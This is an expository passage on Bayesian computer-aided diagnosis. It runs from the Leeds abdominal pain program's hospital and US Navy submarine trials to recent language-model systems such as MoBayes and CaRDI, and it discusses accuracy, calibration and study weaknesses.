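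Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on QMR, made a broader criticism in 1990. They called the usual design the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor who cannot solve a case gives the facts to an all-knowing computer and waits for its answer. They objected that this design makes little use of what the doctor knows about the patient, including whatever the program has no code for. The criticism fits Gorry's program only in part. Gorry admitted that his outline of a session made the user look passive, but a doctor could reject the test the program requested, ask for the next best one, or have the program find the best test of the doctor's own hypothesis.

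Borst reports that clinicians much more readily accepted "critiquing systems", more modest programs that checked a doctor's orders or a patient's records against a few rules. One alerted physicians when a blood transfusion order did not meet accepted criteria, and another when a patient's white cell count had dropped and a drug dose might need changing. These systems used data the hospital had already stored, so doctors had nothing extra to type. The systems did not interview patients or calculate a differential diagnosis.

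## The Leeds abdominal pain system: performance at home and in other hospitals

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to help diagnose acute abdominal pain. It received more clinical testing than any other early Bayesian program. A doctor examined the patient and filled in a fixed form, and the program returned a probability for each disease. Unlike Gorry's and Warner's programs, it did not choose its questions, so its trials provide no evidence about question choice. They do show what happened when doctors in ordinary hospitals used computed probabilities.

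### The form, the data and the calculation

*Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes the original set-up, in which a terminal in a busy clinical department was linked to a KDF9 computer. The program covered seven diagnoses: appendicitis, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), perforated ulcer, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis and "non-specific abdominal pain". Doctors used the last label when they found no cause, or none that needed surgery.

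The program used naive Bayes, with likelihoods from patients' records. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) compared two versions of the program on 472 patients, one using the records of 600 earlier patients and the other using probabilities estimated by six clinicians. The version using records was right in 91.1% of cases and the version using estimates in 82.2%, according to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review of 58 diagnostic programs. But the review also cites a 1971 study by Gustafson and colleagues in which estimates did as well as recorded frequencies.

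De Dombal's group also checked whether different doctors recorded the same finding in the same way. The group left out items that doctors interpreted differently and defined the rest precisely, according to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*.

### The trial at Leeds

During 1971, the group tested the program on 304 patients admitted as emergencies to the General Infirmary at Leeds with abdominal pain that had started within the previous week. They entered the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, recorded on first seeing each patient, and did not show the program's diagnosis to the doctors treating the patient. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. The group published the results in 1972.

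| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Program | 91.8% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |

The program's errors include eight cases in which the disease was not on its list and two in which the doctors could not agree on the findings. Without those ten cases, its accuracy would be 94.9%. The senior doctors also had an advantage because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

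Much of the difference came from appendicitis. The senior doctors diagnosed it in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, and the program did so in six. The doctors also recognised 75 of the 85 patients who did have appendicitis, while the program recognised 84. The program was therefore better at telling the two conditions apart in these patients. A lower threshold for operating would not explain both results. Surgeons might reasonably set one, since missing appendicitis is more dangerous than removing a healthy appendix, but it should also lead them to miss fewer cases.

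### Eight British hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight hospitals. By then the program ran on desktop computers and compared each patient with the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. To measure how well doctors did when they had the program, the trial compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals installed the system with 12,662 seen afterwards.

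| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Appendix already perforated at operation, among appendicitis patients | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the improvements in diagnosis and surgery were too large to be. Doctors operated less often on patients who did not need surgery and reached patients with appendicitis sooner. Greater reluctance to operate would not by itself have produced both changes.

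Part of the improvement in diagnosis came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank. Adams and colleagues counted a blank as an error, and the share of patients whose first doctor left one fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients who received a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 20 when blanks are counted as errors.

The before-and-after design is also a weakness, because doctors may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Adams and colleagues tried to allow for this by introducing the system in stages in four of the hospitals.

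### How much the probabilities contributed

In those four hospitals, 112 doctors were divided into groups that used different parts of the system. Some had only the structured form, while others also had the computer, feedback on their own past performance, or both.

| What the doctors had | First doctor's diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the trial) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
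| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form alone was associated with a gain of 11 points, and adding the computer was associated with a further 8. In a regression analysis, the form and the computer contributed about equally. Feedback seems to have added a few more points, but its separate effect is unclear because the article gives no accuracy figure for doctors who had the form and feedback without the computer.

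Some of the 8 points credited to the computer may not come from its probabilities. Doctors who want a result from the program have a reason to complete the form, and they may think harder about their own diagnosis if they expect a second opinion. Adams and colleagues accept this possibility and write that the whole package "created a climate" in which inexperienced doctors were motivated to do the work correctly. In an earlier trial of computer-aided diagnosis for abdominal pain, clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% over five months, then fell back towards its old level when the computer's feedback stopped.

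The program's accuracy also limited how much its probabilities could help. It was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where both its result and the final diagnosis were known, only slightly better than the doctors' 65.3% across the whole trial. However, the two figures cover different patients, and doctors had not run some obvious cases through the program.

In the critical review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) attributes much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommends that future work focus on these instead of the computer. The four-group trial supports the importance of the form, but doctors who had the computer were more accurate than those with the form alone, so the trial does not support ignoring the computer.

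Despite these results, few hospitals used the program regularly. Hasman blames the time it took, about five minutes per patient for doctors who might see 15 to 20 patients a day. He also suggests that doctors rarely consult a program when they already feel sure. In a study of a system for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases.

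### Other hospitals and the US Navy

Hasman reports that other British studies and many hospitals in a European project covering 19 countries found similar improvements. These results are for the whole package, including the form and the training, so they do not show that the program's probabilities were accurate in each country. Studies of the program's own diagnoses were less favourable.

Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) compared the program with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program's accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%, and an amended version reached 56% to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65% of cases. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The comparison does not support so broad a conclusion, because a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help that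 doctor avoid mistakes.

The US Navy wanted the program for submarines, where the only person on board with medical training is a hospital corpsman, a technician with little clinical experience. Evacuating a patient by helicopter is dangerous and can end the mission. Ryack, Henderson and colleagues tested an adapted version in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego (*An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, 1979). Student corpsmen with about eight hours of instruction examined the patients and filled in the forms.

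| Test of the program's own diagnoses | Patients | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| San Diego, 1978–79 | 133 | 61.6% | 73.7% |
| Three Scottish hospitals, published 1989 | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

If the Navy had followed the program's diagnoses, it would have wrongly kept 5.3% of the San Diego patients on board, compared with 0.6% using the physicians' diagnoses. It would also have evacuated 18.0% unnecessarily, compared with 10.3%. This was a harder test for the program than the Leeds trial, where it used findings recorded by an experienced surgeon. In San Diego it relied on a student's findings, while the physicians examined the patients themselves.

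The Navy also tested corpsmen without the program, at a clinic in Virginia. They were right in 83% of 42 cases, compared with 62% for the program, but 83% of the Virginia patients had non-specific pain, so a corpsman who gave everyone that diagnosis would have scored the same. The corpsmen recognised only about 29% of the more specific diseases, compared with 61% for the program in San Diego.

After further changes to the program for submarine crews, the Navy began a trial at sea in July 1982. Osborne (1983), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*, reports 26 fully documented cases from the first 15 months. The program and the corpsmen each matched the final diagnosis exactly in 19 of them.

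### Why the probabilities did not transfer

Disease rates differ between hospitals. In the year before the British trial, 51% of patients with acute abdominal pain at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross in London. Suppose appendicitis and non-specific pain were the only possible diagnoses, and a set of findings was four times as common in appendicitis. At Leeds in 1971, with 85 cases of appendicitis and 149 of non-specific pain, those findings would give a 70% probability of appendicitis. In a clinic with 5 cases of appendicitis for every 95 of non-specific pain, they would give 17%.

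Differences in disease rates are the easiest problem to correct, because a hospital can count its own diagnoses and replace the priors. But Hasman notes that disease rates depend on who gets referred, and referral can change the likelihoods too. If family doctors send in only the patients who look as if they have appendicitis, even those who turn out to have non-specific pain will have many of its typical signs. Ryack and colleagues note that most of the Leeds patients had already seen a doctor who referred them to hospital, while the Navy's patients had not. Combining records from many places may not help. Borst warns that when a population contains distinct groups, the average case may not resemble any real patient.

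Doctors also differ in what they mean by a finding. Suppose Leeds doctors record "severe" pain in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. If doctors elsewhere use the word more freely, and record it in 90% and 45%, the finding should double the odds of appendicitis. The program, still using the Leeds figures, will multiply them by 4, and new priors cannot correct this. Hasman reports that terms meant different things in different places, that this could make the program dangerous, and that clinicians needed training before they could use it well.

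In San Diego, differences in how people collected the findings may have mattered more than differences in disease rates. The percentages Ryack and colleagues report imply that 71 of the 133 patients (53%) had non-specific pain and 27 (20%) had appendicitis, compared with 49% and 28% in Leeds. These rates are too similar to explain most of a 30-point drop in accuracy. Ryack and colleagues also suspected that the inexperienced corpsmen had not elicited or recorded the findings adequately. Their study cannot separate the effect of poor data collection from differences in the likelihoods, because nobody entered a physician's findings for the same patients.

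The program also cannot diagnose a disease missing from its list. It must divide 100% of the probability among the listed diseases, so if a patient has an unlisted one, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, it may give a high probability to the wrong disease. At Leeds, 8 of the 304 patients (less than 3%) had unlisted diseases. In the submarine trial, 4 of the 26 patients (15%) did, so even a perfect version of the program could have diagnosed at most 85% correctly.

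One of the four had a bleeding ulcer. The program gave non-specific pain a probability above 95%, and the corpsman agreed that the abdomen seemed harmless. But the patient was vomiting blood, so the corpsman recommended evacuation, and the patient recovered ashore after receiving several units of blood. Hasman reports that attempts to extend the program's list of diagnoses to gynaecological disorders and other conditions reduced its performance. Doctors therefore had to judge whether a patient was suitable for the program before using it.

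### Overconfidence from overlapping findings

Even at the hospital that supplied the data, naive Bayes is overconfident when findings overlap, as with the earlier questions about exertion and stairs. If a disease has a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two findings each multiply the odds by 4, the program calculates odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second finding only repeats the first, the odds should be 4 to 9, or 31%, and each further repeat increases the error.

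| Findings recorded, all repeating the first | Naive Bayes | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 4 | 97% | 31% |

Measuring accuracy alone can hide this. If the prior is 50%, one such finding raises the probability to 80%, and a repeat raises it to 94%. The leading diagnosis is the same either way, so the program's accuracy does not change. But a doctor who reads 94% will expect 6 errors in 100 such patients, when there will be 20.

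According to Rogers and colleagues, Norusis and Jacquez argued in 1975 that even small dependencies between symptoms substantially increase errors, and proposed models that account for these dependencies. But better models did not always give better diagnoses, and accuracy usually differed little when researchers compared several methods on the same patients. In one comparison, the accuracy of ten statistical methods differed by at most 13 percentage points, while the accuracy of programs using Bayes' theorem ranged from 57% to 100% across studies. The choice of diseases and data seemed to affect accuracy more than the choice of formula.

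In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher applied a method that allows for dependence between symptoms to hospital records of acute abdominal pain. The CLRC, a research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, reports results for this method on 6,387 patients in Edinburgh, with 33 symptoms and nine possible diagnoses. The method was right in 65% of cases, compared with 74% for naive Bayes and 76% for consultants.

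A likely reason is lack of data. If each of the 33 symptoms is either present or absent, there are more than 8 billion combinations, and 6,387 patients can represent very few of them. Naive Bayes needs only the frequency of each symptom in each disease, which can be estimated much more reliably from the same records. These accuracy figures do not show which Edinburgh version gave more trustworthy probabilities, because a less accurate program can be better calibrated.

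### Calibration in the Leeds and submarine trials

The published results of the Leeds and British multicentre trials show how often the program's leading diagnosis was correct, but they do not compare its stated probabilities with observed frequencies. In the 1971 trial, the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%. This average does not measure calibration, because it combines patients given 60% with patients given 99%. Checking calibration would require counting the errors in each group separately.

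Osborne's list of submarine cases allows a rough check of the program's probabilities. The program gave its leading diagnosis a probability above 95% in 23 of the 26 cases, and 17 of those 23 diagnoses (74%) were correct. If each had a 95% chance of being correct, the probability of six or more errors would be below 1 in 1,000.

Four of the six errors were in patients whose diseases were not on the list. Osborne considered some of the mismatches reasonable, such as diagnosing renal colic (pain from a kidney stone) in a patient with a urinary infection. Two of the other 19 patients were misdiagnosed, and a well-calibrated program would make at least two errors in about a quarter of samples this size. Diseases missing from the list therefore account for most of the overconfidence in this sample, which is too small to detect any effect of overlapping findings.

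The reported cases may also be unrepresentative. Osborne's team checked medical logs on the submarines and found that corpsmen had sent in only 10 to 20% of eligible cases, partly because of the paperwork. At that rate, the five-year trial would end with only that share of the data it needed to validate the program.

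## MoBayes and CaRDI: a Bayesian engine with a language model as its interface

The Leeds program could not hold a conversation, so a doctor had to examine each patient and fill in its form. A large language model can take over part of this work by phrasing questions in everyday words and sorting free-text replies into fixed categories. MoBayes, which Kesmen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, gives a language model only those two jobs. A separate Bayesian module, which is ordinary software with a table of priors and likelihoods, calculates the probabilities, chooses the questions and decides when to stop. CaRDI, which followed in August 2026, is also built around a Bayesian calculation, but it chooses questions by how much harm the answers could prevent.

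### One turn of a MoBayes interview

The patient starts by describing the problem. The language model picks out any findings that are on the module's list, and the module updates its priors with them. Every turn after that has the same steps:

1. The module calculates the expected information gain of each finding it has not asked about and picks the highest.
2. The language model turns the name of that finding into a question.
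3. The patient replies in their own words.
4. Simple text rules classify clear replies such as "yes", and the language model classifies the rest. Either way, the result is a finding, a value and a confidence weight, such as "fever, yes, 0.5".
5. The module updates the probability of every disease, then commits to a diagnosis, asks another question or abstains.

The language model receives only a rough confidence level (low, medium or high), never the probabilities themselves, and uses it to set the tone of the question. A clinician can therefore trace any diagnosis back through the recorded answers and the table of likelihoods.

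With 49 diseases and 314 findings, MoBayes needs only about 154,000 operations, or 50 milliseconds on one processor core, to choose a question. It still looks only one question ahead, as Gorry's program did in 1967.

Guan and Baral assume that patients always report their findings correctly. Real patients say things like "I think so", and a language model can misread what they say. MoBayes handles both problems with soft evidence, which reduces the effect of a doubtful answer on the probabilities. If c is the confidence weight, the module replaces each likelihood with an effective one:

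effective likelihood = c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c)

With a weight of 1, the formula is the ordinary Bayesian update. As the weight approaches 0, the effective likelihood approaches 1 for every disease, so the answer has less and less effect. The last column below applies the formula to the earlier chest-pain patient, whose coronary probability starts at 10%, after a "yes" to the question about exertion.

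| Label | Weight | Typical reply | Coronary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 1.00 | "Yes", "definitely" | 40% |
| Likely | 0.80 | Needs some interpretation | 23% |
| Uncertain | 0.50 | "I think so", "maybe" | 15% |
| Unlikely | 0.25 | Only partly related to the question | 12% |
| Very unlikely | 0.05 | Contradictory | 10% |

A weight of 0.5 means the module treats the reply as twice as likely to come from a patient with the finding as from one without it. It doesn't mean the patient has a 50% chance of having the finding.

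The choice of weights can change what happens to a patient. A firm "no" to the exertion question lowers the coronary probability to 2.5%, below the 4.8% threshold for emergency care. A hesitant "I don't think so", with a weight of 0.5, lowers it only to 6.7%, so the patient should still seek emergency care. Kesmen and colleagues use the same five weights for every finding and did not check the weights against how often hesitant patients turn out to be right.

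The module also ignores this doubt when it chooses a question, because it calculates information gain as if the patient will answer clearly. A question that patients tend to answer unreliably can therefore score as high as one they answer reliably. The effect was probably small in the trials, where the average weight was about 0.9.

### Stopping, committing and abstaining

MoBayes asks at least 12 questions before it can commit. Kesmen and colleagues included this warm-up period because the early probabilities depend mainly on the priors and the opening complaint. MoBayes then applies the commit threshold described earlier. If it reaches the question limit and abstains, a clinic could pass the case to a clinician.

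In one sample interview, a simulated patient with a collapsed lung reports chest pain that gets worse with breathing. The program's third question is what colour the patient's rash is, although the patient has no rash. Later, the program asks whether the patient smokes and, separately, whether the patient used to smoke. At question 14, it asks whether the patient has had a collapsed lung before, and the patient says yes. After 15 questions, it puts the probability of a collapsed lung at 0.999.

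The rash question comes from measuring information gain across all 49 diseases, including those already unlikely. Kesmen and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to questions that separate the leading three or five diseases, much as Warner's program separated the leading two. The best of five settings raised accuracy on 50 cases from 76% to 88%, but one setting lowered it to 72%. Their main results do not use this method.

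Kesmen and colleagues set the commit threshold by maximising the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and coverage. With the two language models that performed best, the resulting threshold was only 0.20. The program could therefore name a disease to which it assigned a probability of only 20%. It committed to a diagnosis in 48 of 50 cases, and 39 of those diagnoses were right. Like selective accuracy, the harmonic mean ignores how much harm each wrong diagnosis does. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same cases on which they reported the results, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

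A clinic that wants fewer errors can raise the threshold. Kesmen and colleagues let each interview finish and then applied different thresholds to the final probabilities. The figures below are for MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano, a small and inexpensive language model.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 72% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 88% |

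The last row allows a rough check of calibration. In 32 cases the program gave its leading disease a probability of at least 0.95, and 28 of those diagnoses were correct. If each had a 95% chance of being right, four or more errors would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't establish it. Kesmen and colleagues call their thresholds calibrated, but they set them using a score that doesn't measure how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

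### Results with simulated patients

Most of the trials used DDXPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases, which Fansi Tchango and colleagues released in 2022. MoBayes learned its likelihoods by counting findings in the 1.03 million training records, and the researchers tested it on records they had set aside. Another language model played the patient by answering from the record.

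The researchers also used AgentClinic-MedQA, a set of simulated consultations based on questions from the US medical licensing examination. The set has no training records, so GPT-5.4-nano generated the table of likelihoods. In the table below, MoBayes uses GPT-5.4-nano as its interface throughout.

| Test | Cases | MoBayes correct | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, against language models working alone | 50 | 78% | 60% (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
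| AgentClinic, against language models working alone | 50 | 76% | 66% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DDXPlus, against other diagnostic systems | 100 | 82% | 60% (prompt for Bayesian reasoning) |
| DDXPlus, with a different patient simulator | 100 | 81% | 56% (MEDDxAgent) |
| AgentClinic, against other diagnostic systems | 100 | 70% | 80% (modified MEDDxAgent) |

MoBayes was clearly better than the alternatives on DDXPlus. An interview with MoBayes cost about 1.4 cents, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4 and 25.0 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate of the large models working alone. Two of the less accurate models, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B, cost slightly less than MoBayes. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

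MEDDxAgent, which did better on AgentClinic, uses a language model in several roles, such as taking the history and making the diagnosis. Its original version scored 71%, about the same as MoBayes. Kesmen and colleagues also tested a version that could not search the medical literature and used randomly chosen example cases, which scored 80%. Its lead over MoBayes could be due to chance, since there were only 100 cases and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (61% to 79% for MoBayes and 72% to 88% for the modified MEDDxAgent). The modified version also processed more than three times as much text per case.

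Samples of 50 cases give unstable results. The AgentClinic figures imply that MoBayes scored 76% on the first 50 cases and 64% on the next 50, while on DDXPlus it rose from 78% to 86%. MoBayes also scored 78%, 76% and 70% in different comparisons on 50 DDXPlus cases that appear to use the same version of the program.

### How much the separation contributes

Kesmen and colleagues argue that diagnosis should not depend on a language model's reasoning, because the model keeps no explicit record of its probabilities and its stated confidence is unreliable. They attribute the better results to separating language from inference, rather than to better medical information. They also say that a hospital can adapt MoBayes to its own patients by changing the table, without retraining the language model.

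The DDXPlus results can't establish this, because MoBayes had information that the other systems lacked. It had a list of the 49 possible diseases and the frequency of each finding in more than a million records from the same source as the test cases. Giving the list to a language model working alone did not help, but the list contains much less information than the frequencies.

The AgentClinic results offer a fairer comparison, because MoBayes got its likelihoods from the same small language model that the other systems used. When prompted to state and update its own probabilities, that model scored 63%, compared with 70% for MoBayes. On DDXPlus, where MoBayes had the training records, the gap was 22 points instead of 7. When asked to reason step by step, the model scored 71% on AgentClinic, slightly better than MoBayes.

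To remove the information advantage, Kesmen and colleagues ran another experiment in which GPT-5.4 wrote a table of likelihoods for 18 diseases. They then compared MoBayes using that table with GPT-5.4 working alone, and repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each test had 50 simulated patients.

| Diagnosis correct | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model working alone | 72% | 70% |
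| MoBayes with a small model as its interface | 70% | 64% |
| Small model working alone | 52% | 62% |
| Bayesian module given every finding exactly | 76% | 74% |
| MoBayes on patients generated by the other large model | 52% | 42% |

With the same source of knowledge, the large model alone did slightly better than MoBayes in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that separating language from inference is more accurate. It does suggest that a cheap model with a Bayesian module can come close to an expensive one at a tenth of the price per token or less. MoBayes also did better than the large models on the rarer diseases, but each group had few patients.

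Even this experiment favours the Bayesian module, because the generated patients' findings were independent once the disease was fixed, as naive Bayes assumes. The researchers decided each symptom separately, using probabilities from the same language model. In real patients, findings overlap, which made the Leeds program's method prone to overconfidence.

The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the likelihoods matching the patients. When the patients came from the other model's table, accuracy fell by 18 points in one direction and 22 in the other. The two tables gave similar likelihoods for the findings they shared (correlation 0.93), but they shared only 45, so the program could use only about half of the new patients' findings. The Leeds program had a similar problem in other hospitals, where doctors described findings differently.

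The tests on DDXPlus have the same weakness as Gorry's 1967 tests on simulated bone tumour patients. One generator produced both the training and test records, so high accuracy shows that the program recovered the generator's probabilities. Real patients may have different symptoms, and a hospital without a million diagnosed records would have to get its likelihoods elsewhere.

Separating the two tasks also makes the program depend on how well the language model understands patients. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses made by MoBayes with six different language models. In 49% of them, the module received at least three "yes" answers for findings the patient did not have. Either the simulated patient invented these findings or the language model misread the replies. In 19%, the table could not reliably distinguish the diseases even when the module had every true finding.

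Abstention gave little protection against patients' bad answers. When the simulated patient was confused and forgetful, selective accuracy dropped from 81% to 71%, but MoBayes still gave a diagnosis in 96% of cases. A Bayesian module can reach a confident result from false information because it cannot detect that a clear answer is wrong.

The program is also limited to a closed list of diseases. Every test patient had one of them, so the trials don't show what happens when a patient has something else. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that the program would abstain because no listed disease would become probable enough. It may, but the Leeds program gave a high probability to the wrong diagnosis for the submarine patient, whose bleeding ulcer wasn't on its list.

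### Systems that take their probabilities from the language model

MoBayes may use a language model to write its table, but it then calculates every posterior from fixed numbers. In several related systems, the language model supplies the probabilities during the interview. BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, derives them from the model's predictions and chooses questions by expected information gain. MedClarify (Wong and colleagues, 2026) also uses information gain to separate candidate diagnoses that the language model has proposed and weighted. In ACTMED, the test-selection system, the model simulates possible test results and estimates how each would change the probability of disease. Microsoft's MAI-DxO also relies on the language model for such estimates.

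| System | Source of the probabilities | How it values a question |
|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | Counts from records, or a table written in advance by a language model | Expected information gain |
| CaRDI on DDXPlus | Counts from records, with a small contribution from a language model | Expected reduction in clinical loss |
| BED-LLM | Language model, during the interview | Expected information gain |
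| MedClarify | Language model, during the interview | Expected information gain |
| ACTMED | Language model, during the interview | Expected change in belief |

A language model used this way needs no table of likelihoods or fixed list of diseases. But a clinician can't check its estimates against a table, and the posteriors may not average back to the prior.

### CaRDI and the cost of missing a disease

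*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing questions by information gain because, as the chest-pain example illustrated, a question can make a program more certain without making the patient safer. CaRDI therefore chooses questions by how much they reduce estimated clinical loss.

CaRDI keeps two sets of probabilities for each patient. Its diagnostic belief estimates which disease is the main diagnosis, and its safety belief estimates which diseases belong on the differential. DDXPlus supplies the data for both, because each record gives a main disease and a reference differential with a weight for each disease. If a record gives reflux as the main disease, with weights of 0.8 for reflux and 0.2 for acute coronary syndrome, it counts as one case of reflux for the diagnostic belief, and as 0.8 cases of reflux and 0.2 of acute coronary syndrome for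 the safety belief.

The program updates both beliefs with naive Bayes after each answer. When it stops, it returns the leading diagnosis and every disease whose safety probability is above a cut-off. It can therefore keep acute coronary syndrome on the list even when reflux is much more likely to be the main diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues measure the quality of this result with a loss between 0 and 1:

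loss = 0.5 × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (weighted share of the reference differential that is missing)

Severe diseases count double in the second part. Suppose the reference differential gives weights of 0.5 to reflux, 0.3 to chest-wall pain and 0.2 to acute coronary syndrome, which doubles to 0.4 because it is severe. If the program correctly puts reflux first but leaves out acute coronary syndrome, the missing share is 0.4 out of 1.2, or one third. The loss is then 0.17.

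This loss only partly reflects severity. Omitting a severe disease counts twice as much as omitting a mild one, whereas in the chest-pain example a missed coronary case counted 20 times as much as a needless emergency visit. A wrong leading diagnosis adds 0.5 to the loss whichever disease the patient has. The loss also has no penalty for unnecessary entries, so a program that returned all 49 diseases would avoid every omission penalty.

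### Correcting the estimate and choosing a question

During an interview, the program has no access to the true disease or the reference differential, so it estimates the loss from its two beliefs. If those beliefs are overconfident, the estimate will be too low. CaRDI corrects the estimate with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out cases to set an error bound.

Zhou and colleagues took 441 cases that they had not used to build the model and simulated interviews with randomly chosen questions. For each number of questions from zero to ten, they subtracted the estimated loss from the real loss in every case and used the 398th smallest difference as the correction. The program adds this correction to its estimate, unless the correction is negative, and treats the result as an upper bound on the loss.

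A ranking argument explains why the 398th difference is used. If a new case resembles the held-out ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 442 places when ranked among them. The chance that it is no larger than the 398th is therefore at least 398/442, or just over 90%, so the real loss should stay within the bound at least that often.

CaRDI then compares stopping now with asking more questions. It uses the two beliefs to select up to eight questions at a time and simulates 200 continuations, looking up to two questions ahead. Each question adds a penalty of 0.02, so another question is worth asking only if it is expected to lower the final bound by more than that. The search can plan to stop or continue depending on the patient's answer. It can also find two questions that are useful together when neither is useful alone, which Gorry's program could not do.

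### What the 490-case test found

Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 DDXPlus cases. Each interview started with the patient's age, sex and one finding, and the program could ask up to ten questions. The table compares CaRDI's results with those of adapted versions of BED-LLM and ACTMED. All three used the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

| | CaRDI | BED-LLM | ACTMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 96.4% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
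| Leading diagnosis wrong, among 115 severe cases | 3.3% | 8.7% | 20.9% |
| Questions asked | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Average clinical loss | 0.059 | 0.442 | 0.397 |

Most of CaRDI's advantage in clinical loss comes from its longer lists, which averaged 15.2 diagnoses to ACTMED's 3.8. When Zhou and colleagues limited both systems to three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower than ACTMED's, compared with 85% lower in the table. They attribute the remaining difference to CaRDI's more accurate leading diagnoses.

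Despite its long lists, CaRDI omitted at least one severe disease on the reference differential in 30% of cases. A list of 15 possibilities is also of limited use to a clinician deciding what to do next, and the trial did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with it.

The safety belief helps to choose which diagnoses go on a short list. With five diagnoses per patient, ranking the alternatives by safety belief rather than by diagnostic probability and severity reduced the weighted share of the differential missing from the list by about 31%, though about 40% was still missing. The safety belief did better partly because it was trained on the same kind of reference differentials that the researchers used to score it.

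To test their main argument, Zhou and colleagues had CaRDI choose its questions by entropy instead of clinical risk, and kept the rest of the program the same. Choosing by clinical risk gave a 21.5% lower loss (0.059 versus 0.075), reduced the share of cases with a severe omission from 39% to 30%, and needed slightly fewer questions. The leading diagnosis was no more accurate (96.4% with clinical risk and 96.6% with entropy), so the benefit was a better list of alternative diagnoses.

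Choosing the question by clinical risk did improve diagnosis when the program could ask only one. In a separate sample of 980 cases, this method was 3 points more accurate than the entropy method, although both left almost the same average uncertainty. In one case, a patient with viral pharyngitis (a sore throat caused by a virus) initially reported only a cough. The entropy method asked about pain, which reduced uncertainty but led to the wrong diagnosis. The risk method reached the correct diagnosis by asking about sweating, even though the answer slightly increased uncertainty.

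These results mainly test the Bayesian calculation, because the language model did very little. It scored the 49 diseases once, using the opening information, and CaRDI gave those scores so little weight that rating one disease 100 times as likely as another would change their relative odds by only about 10%. The answers to later questions came straight from the patient's record, so no reply was hesitant or misunderstood. CaRDI's accuracy was between 96.1% and 96.7% with three different language models. The adapted BED-LLM was equally accurate with all three, which suggests that it also relied little on the language model in this test. The comparison therefore can't show whether language models supply poor probabilities.

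CaRDI had a smaller advantage when the language model also recalculated the probabilities after each reply. Zhou and colleagues tested this setup on MediQ, a set of medical questions with four possible answers each. CaRDI was correct in 66.9% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative that also had to ask for information.

### Why the guarantee applies only at a fixed turn

When CaRDI stopped, the real loss exceeded its bound in 6.87% of the 490 cases, within the researchers' target of 10%. The bound comes from a correction that makes CaRDI's estimate of the average loss more cautious. Without the correction, the real loss exceeded the estimate in 37.35% of cases. Even a good estimate of an average will often be too low for an individual case, so this figure doesn't by itself mean that the uncorrected estimate was poor.

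The mathematical guarantee applies when every interview stops after the same number of questions. CaRDI, however, is more likely to stop when its estimated loss is low. A low estimate may be correct, or the program may have underestimated the patient's risk, so stopping on low estimates can select the cases where the bound fails.

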